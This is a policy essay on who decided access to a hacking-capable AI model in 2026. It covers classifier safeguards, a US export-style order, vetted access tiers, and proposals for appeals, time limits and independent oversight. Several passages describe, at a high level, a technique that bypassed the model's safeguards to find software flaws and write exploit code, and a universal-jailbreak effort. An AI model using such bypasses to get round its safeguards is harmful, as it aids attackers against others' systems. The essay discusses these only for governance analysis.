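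On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Paying customers anywhere could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, went only to the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would affect some harmless requests.

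Almost all the affected requests are probably harmless. Suppose a million people each have one session, 5 per cent of the sessions trigger the classifiers, and the classifiers catch all ten malicious users. Then 49,990 of the 50,000 affected sessions belong to honest people. It would be hard to justify denying them access altogether, as a rule requiring a doctor's certificate would have done to some of Mill's honest buyers of poison. Getting an answer from a slightly weaker model is a much smaller burden. The classifiers also treat everyone alike, unlike a list of approved users.

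Fable 5's safeguards also included the secret limit on help with rival models that Konwinski criticised. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users can complain about a limit, or take their work elsewhere because of it, only if they know it exists.

### The American order

Three days after the release, at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

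The letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

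If Anthropic's tests are right, the order protected hardly anyone from that technique. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and officials had some reason to worry about more dangerous techniques. In a brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. A government that learns of one successful technique may reasonably want a pause while it looks for others.

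The form of the order is harder to defend. An American criminal could misuse the trick as easily as a foreign one, so nationality was a poor guide to danger. The order also cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If companies start checking, foreign dissidents will have to identify themselves before using a hosted model.

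On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining controls four days later, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

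The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models that matter for national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. The company and the department had negotiated what was in effect a national system for approving AI models, and Congress had not voted on it.

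### Access at the end of 2026

Anthropic reorganised vetted access in October. Security workers can apply for one of three tiers under its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defence Access is open to individuals as well as organisations and covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff break into systems with the owner's permission. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks, and Anthropic and the US government review each application together. By December, qualifying American public bodies could also use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on a government cloud service.

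The public can still use Fable, but even hosted access to Anthropic's best models requires payment. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) notes that the company's free plan includes neither Fable nor Opus.

| Decision | What it was for | How they made it | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | To give defenders a head start | Selection, with only a general description of who qualified | Anthropic |
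| 2 June: extension to about 150 more | To protect systems on which many people depend | An estimate of the damage an attack could do | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| 9 June: public release of Fable 5 | To offer general use while blocking dangerous requests | Tests by Anthropic, two governments and private firms | Anthropic |
| 12 June: ban on foreign nationals | To protect national security, without further details | A letter with immediate effect | US Commerce Department |
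| 30 June: end of the ban | To restore access with stronger safeguards | Private negotiation | US Commerce Department |
| October: three tiers of vetted access | To let more defenders use the models | Published requirements | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier |

By October, Anthropic had the better procedure because it had published its requirements for access. The Commerce Department had a stronger claim to decide, since it answers to an elected president, but it explained its decisions less than Anthropic did.

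### Whether a company may choose the recipients

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. When AI companies choose who may use their models, they help decide which defenders succeed. Critics object that no private company has the right to make that choice, however well it chooses.

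1. Whoever chooses which organisations get the best tool for repairing software also decides whose systems stay exposed for longer.
2. Many people depend on those systems, and they have not agreed to bear the extra risk.
3. Only those people, or a body entitled to act for them, can give someone the right to decide how to distribute such a risk.
4. An AI company's owners and customers are not such a body.
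5. An AI company therefore has no right to choose the recipients.

Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose in April, because withholding the model from everyone would have left every system exposed and releasing it to everyone would have helped attackers. That is a good defence of the company's first decisions. A doctor at the scene of a train crash may decide whom to treat first without being appointed, but she should hand over when the ambulance service arrives, and she has no claim to run it afterwards. By the time Anthropic published its three tiers, it had been in charge of vetting for six months.

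The company's criterion also shows why the choice is political. Counting the people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to save the most people from harm, but it favours large suppliers and large countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on a system that serves only Kenyans could not affect 100 million people. Anthropic applied the figure to most but not all of its partners, and says it wants to reach more countries. Still, someone who thinks every country has an equal claim to protect its own hospitals would have chosen differently, and technical knowledge cannot settle which view is right.

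Foreign defenders also have to trust the company. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that India's cybersecurity agency tried Mythos only on small sets of data because it did not want to send sensitive information to someone else's servers. It also cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. If that is true, Anthropic was asking foreign governments to show it the weaknesses in their systems while it helped an American agency break into other people's. Anthropic might sincerely promise to keep the two kinds of work separate, but the Indian agency would have no way to check that it did.

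### Whether a government may use access to punish a company

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests a reason for caution about letting a government decide on access, as critics of private control usually want. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes a dispute over military uses of Claude as the background to the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. One court later blocked one such designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from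 its systems.

Given this history, some people suspected that the June order was another punishment. An article in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, said the administration may have been strong-arming a company it disliked. The order applied only to Anthropic, although the company says its competitors' models could do the same things. But Amazon, which drew the government's attention to the problem, is a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to help punish it. Anthropic had also just released what it called its most capable public model, so officials worried about hacking had reason to examine it before other models. They lifted the ban within three weeks.

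The motive is unclear from the available evidence, largely because the order was secret. If the Commerce Department had published the level of hacking ability that justified a ban, anyone could have checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded it too. A government acting in good faith would have benefited as much as Anthropic, because it could have shown that it was applying the same rule to everyone.

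Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to tighten their control over AI whether or not people approve. States have taken control of earlier weapons and surveillance technology, and he thinks they will not tolerate private companies owning systems that can attack critical infrastructure. In his account, this begins informally, when an administration tells developers it would like a part in security decisions and they agree, partly because they fear something worse. He also thinks the control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to watch and slow everyone else's. The church could not have used a large printing press in this way to stop others from printing.

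Leicht therefore concentrates on dividing the power. He wants intelligence agencies to share it with civilian ones, the executive with the legislature, and the government with outside organisations. The June settlement did very little of this. Anthropic made its promises only to the executive. Leicht's prediction is less certain than he makes it sound, since governments lost control of encryption and may lose control of models that people can copy. But his remedy is sensible even if he is wrong about the future, because a government can misuse its control over one company without controlling all AI.

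### Resilience instead of restriction

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that both the company and the government focused on the wrong problem. The American policy institute expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within about a year, so it thinks restrictions would delay wider access only briefly while making the public more dependent on a few companies and agencies. It wants governments to work on resilience, the ability of systems to withstand attacks, for example by repairing flaws faster and detecting intruders by their behaviour.

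The institute's best evidence is that while the Trump administration was restricting Mythos in the name of cybersecurity, it was also proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of the agency that protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattacks. The institute adds that foreign countries have learned that Washington can cut off access to American AI without warning, so they may turn to Chinese models. According to Business Standard, however, China's commerce ministry has talked with technology companies about banning exports of the country's best models. A country that switches to Chinese models may therefore face the same risk a few years later.

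Glasswing combined restriction with resilience, because its partners used the period of restricted access to repair their software. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction a permanent practice. This objection is persuasive, though less so for biological threats, where defences take much longer to build.

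### Two letters about open weights and slowing down

Two public letters from the AI industry in July, both described by Truthout, seemed to recommend opposite policies. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which called for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which drew over 1,300 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development at the frontier.

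Somebody could consistently sign both letters, because governments could slow work on the most capable models and still let developers publish the weights of older ones once defenders have dealt with their dangers. The letters conflict only over models that are both very capable and open.

Anthropic's position falls between them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety tests for open and closed models alike, not a ban on open weights. After the June order, the company also asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules can still favor closed models. The government accepted Fable 5 because its classifiers blocked dangerous requests, but Leicht points out that this method can never work for open weights, since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A test that requires effective safeguards would therefore let a closed model with Mythos's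 abilities pass and an open one fail.

That result would be fair if the open model really was more dangerous. Building regulations apply the same fire test to wood and brick, although wood is less likely to pass. But Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from the difference, so it should not write the test.

Truthout objects that neither letter challenges private ownership. It argues that open weights would spread AI through the economy while a few corporations kept the data centres, chips and cloud services. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which dominate those markets, all signed the open-weights letter. Slowing frontier development could make the few companies doing it indispensable to the government, which would need their help to define the dangers. Truthout expects a two-tier arrangement in which AI is everywhere but control over it is concentrated at the top.

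This fairly describes what the letters leave out. But the law can restrain private companies, as it does electricity suppliers, so the public doesn't necessarily have to own AI to control it. Ownership matters more for the direction of research, because a regulator can forbid a company to sell something dangerous but can seldom make it develop something useful that would lose money.

### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

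Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic has partly done it. An independent researcher can apply for Defence Access with a photo ID, a description of her work and a paid account, and the company aims to answer within two days. This is much closer to licensing than to choosing favoured customers. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have existed for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. But meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, and there is no target date for decisions on Specialized Access. The safeguards that Vagle borrows from film censorship would entitle an applicant to a decision by a fixed date.

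Governments also need criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic has proposed four for judging a technique that bypasses safeguards: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same things without any bypass. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI. A regulator could usefully start from it but should be free to change it.

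Criteria are of limited use to people who cannot find out why they failed to meet them. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can apply again after seven days with better evidence, but this is not an appeal, because the same company decides again. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. It may have to act quickly against a suspected attacker, and explaining the reason could help the attacker avoid detection later. A tribunal could let the company suspend access immediately, and the tribunal could then examine the evidence in private.

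Appeals can also restrain a government. A court blocked one of the designations against Anthropic, for example. But courts are often too slow for disputes about access. The June order lasted 18 days, and a company that expects to win its case in a year may still give in if it is losing customers every day. The law should therefore require a judge to review such orders within days.

### An independent body and public participation

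When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be ideal for running large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not say who would appoint the members. If the AI companies appointed them, the body would be more competent than any single company but would still lack the right to decide for the public. If the president could dismiss them, the body could become another means of punishing companies. It would be better for the legislature to appoint members for fixed terms, as many countries do with central bankers, and to let allied governments nominate some, because those governments also depend on the outcome. That would be delegation in Dahl's sense as long as the legislature could judge the body's work and replace its members.

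Some researchers would involve citizens directly. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish six levels at which a company or government can hand a decision to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. Their example is rules on persuasion by AI. The table applies the levels to the decision whether to release a model that is good at hacking.

| Level | Who decides about release |
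|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | An assembly gives advice, and the company interprets it |
| 2 | The assembly's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | The assembly's decision is binding |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically, for instance when a model passes a certain hacking test |
| 5 | Democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

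Anthropic consulted officials about Glasswing but made the decision itself, so the decision was at level 0. Ovadya and colleagues mention that a company might put release decisions at level 2. Level 4 has an advantage for dangerous models, because a company cannot avoid the process by choosing not to start it. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that higher levels can be harmful if the process is poor, since badly informed participants could bind everyone to a bad decision.

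The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes bringing more people into more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation is not needed to make AI legitimate, duplicates existing institutions, takes so many resources that it leads to injustice, has moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics that eight common arguments against democratising AI seem plausible but are misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks and warn only against dismissing it too early.

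Both sides are partly right about decisions on access. Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy fails here because Anthropic was distributing risks among people who had never agreed to let it. His point about duplication is weakened by the poor performance of the existing institutions, which in June produced a letter without reasons. He is much more persuasive about resources. No assembly could read every application for vetted access, and the people with enough free time to try would not be typical of the population. Participation may also be the wrong remedy for someone whose local hospital has weak security, since she needs the hospital to repair its software more than she needs a seat in an assembly.

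Himmelreich concludes that reformers should make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of widening participation. Decisions about access can combine the two approaches. An assembly or a legislature could decide, perhaps once a year, how much risk is acceptable and whose systems come first, and an independent agency could apply those decisions to individual models and applicants. People with the relevant training would then make the technical judgements, while a body with the right to do so would choose between large suppliers and small countries.

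### Time limits

When a restriction expires, anyone who wants to keep it has to defend it again. According to the Stimson Center, the executive order that the president signed on 2 June provides for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. The order of 12 June, by contrast, ended when the government was satisfied. A law could allow an emergency ban for, say, two weeks, after which the government would need approval from a court or the legislature to extend it.

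Companies' restrictions should expire in the same way. Amodei has said that Anthropic planned a wide release of Mythos for February 2026 but delayed it by four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). The delay may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could make it justify a fifth month. An independent body could require Anthropic to show every three months how many flaws its partners had repaired and what would happen if it widened access. If repairs had stopped, further delay would do little good.

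When a restriction expires, the body might admit more vetted users or let ordinary customers ask the model about hacking. Either step could be reversed if it went badly. Expiry should not automatically lead to publication of the weights. A time limit on restricting a dangerous biological capability would also have to allow for many renewals.

### More holders and publicly owned models

When several companies have comparable models, each has less power. A security firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, and no company can get far enough ahead to rule by exclusive access. But the two companies adopted similar rules within weeks of each other, so a firm that one considers suspicious may be rejected by both. Competition between American companies also gives no protection from the American government, which could send the same letter to all of them. A foreign government that wants to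 avoid that risk needs a supplier outside the United States or a model of its own.

Public ownership would answer Truthout's complaint. A public laboratory could develop models for schools, courts and hospitals without needing to make a profit, and a national security agency could run one on its own servers, which would remove the Indian agency's worry about sending its secrets abroad. But public ownership would be expensive, and a government that owned a leading model and also decided whether its competitors could release theirs would have a reason to refuse them. It could also use its model against its opponents. A public laboratory should therefore be independent of the body that licenses models, and ideally there should be several, run by universities, states or groups of countries.

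A government can get some of the benefits of ownership without owning anything. In June, a public inspector with copies of the models could have told people whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could do what Fable 5 had done, so they would not have had to rely on Anthropic's word.

### Wide benefits without wide access

Most of the people who benefited from Mythos in 2026 never used it. When the maintainers of Linux or FFmpeg fix a flaw that the model found, everyone who installs the update is safer. The drug-discovery tool in Seger and colleagues' example would also benefit people who never use it.

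Anthropic has also built products that use the model without giving customers its full abilities. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their programs through Claude Security, a service that recommends repairs for human experts to review. Under the verification programme, approved security firms can use the models on behalf of clients, who receive only the finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source projects, which often have no security budget.

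These schemes spread much of the benefit of a hacking model while limiting who can use the dangerous part. They are less suitable for abilities that people need to use themselves. A biologist exploring a new idea cannot order the finished result, because she does not yet know what to ask for. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards also sent most biology questions to a weaker model. Gladstein's dissident would be safer if her phone's software had fewer flaws, but she would still have no private help with planning a protest.

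The company that holds a restricted model still chooses who benefits. Anthropic decides which open-source projects receive its credits. A clinic with old equipment gains nothing from a software fix that its supplier never delivers. A legislature that restricts a model could, for example, require the company, as a condition of holding it, to scan the software of public hospitals, water suppliers and election offices at cost and to report how many of the flaws it found are still unfixed.
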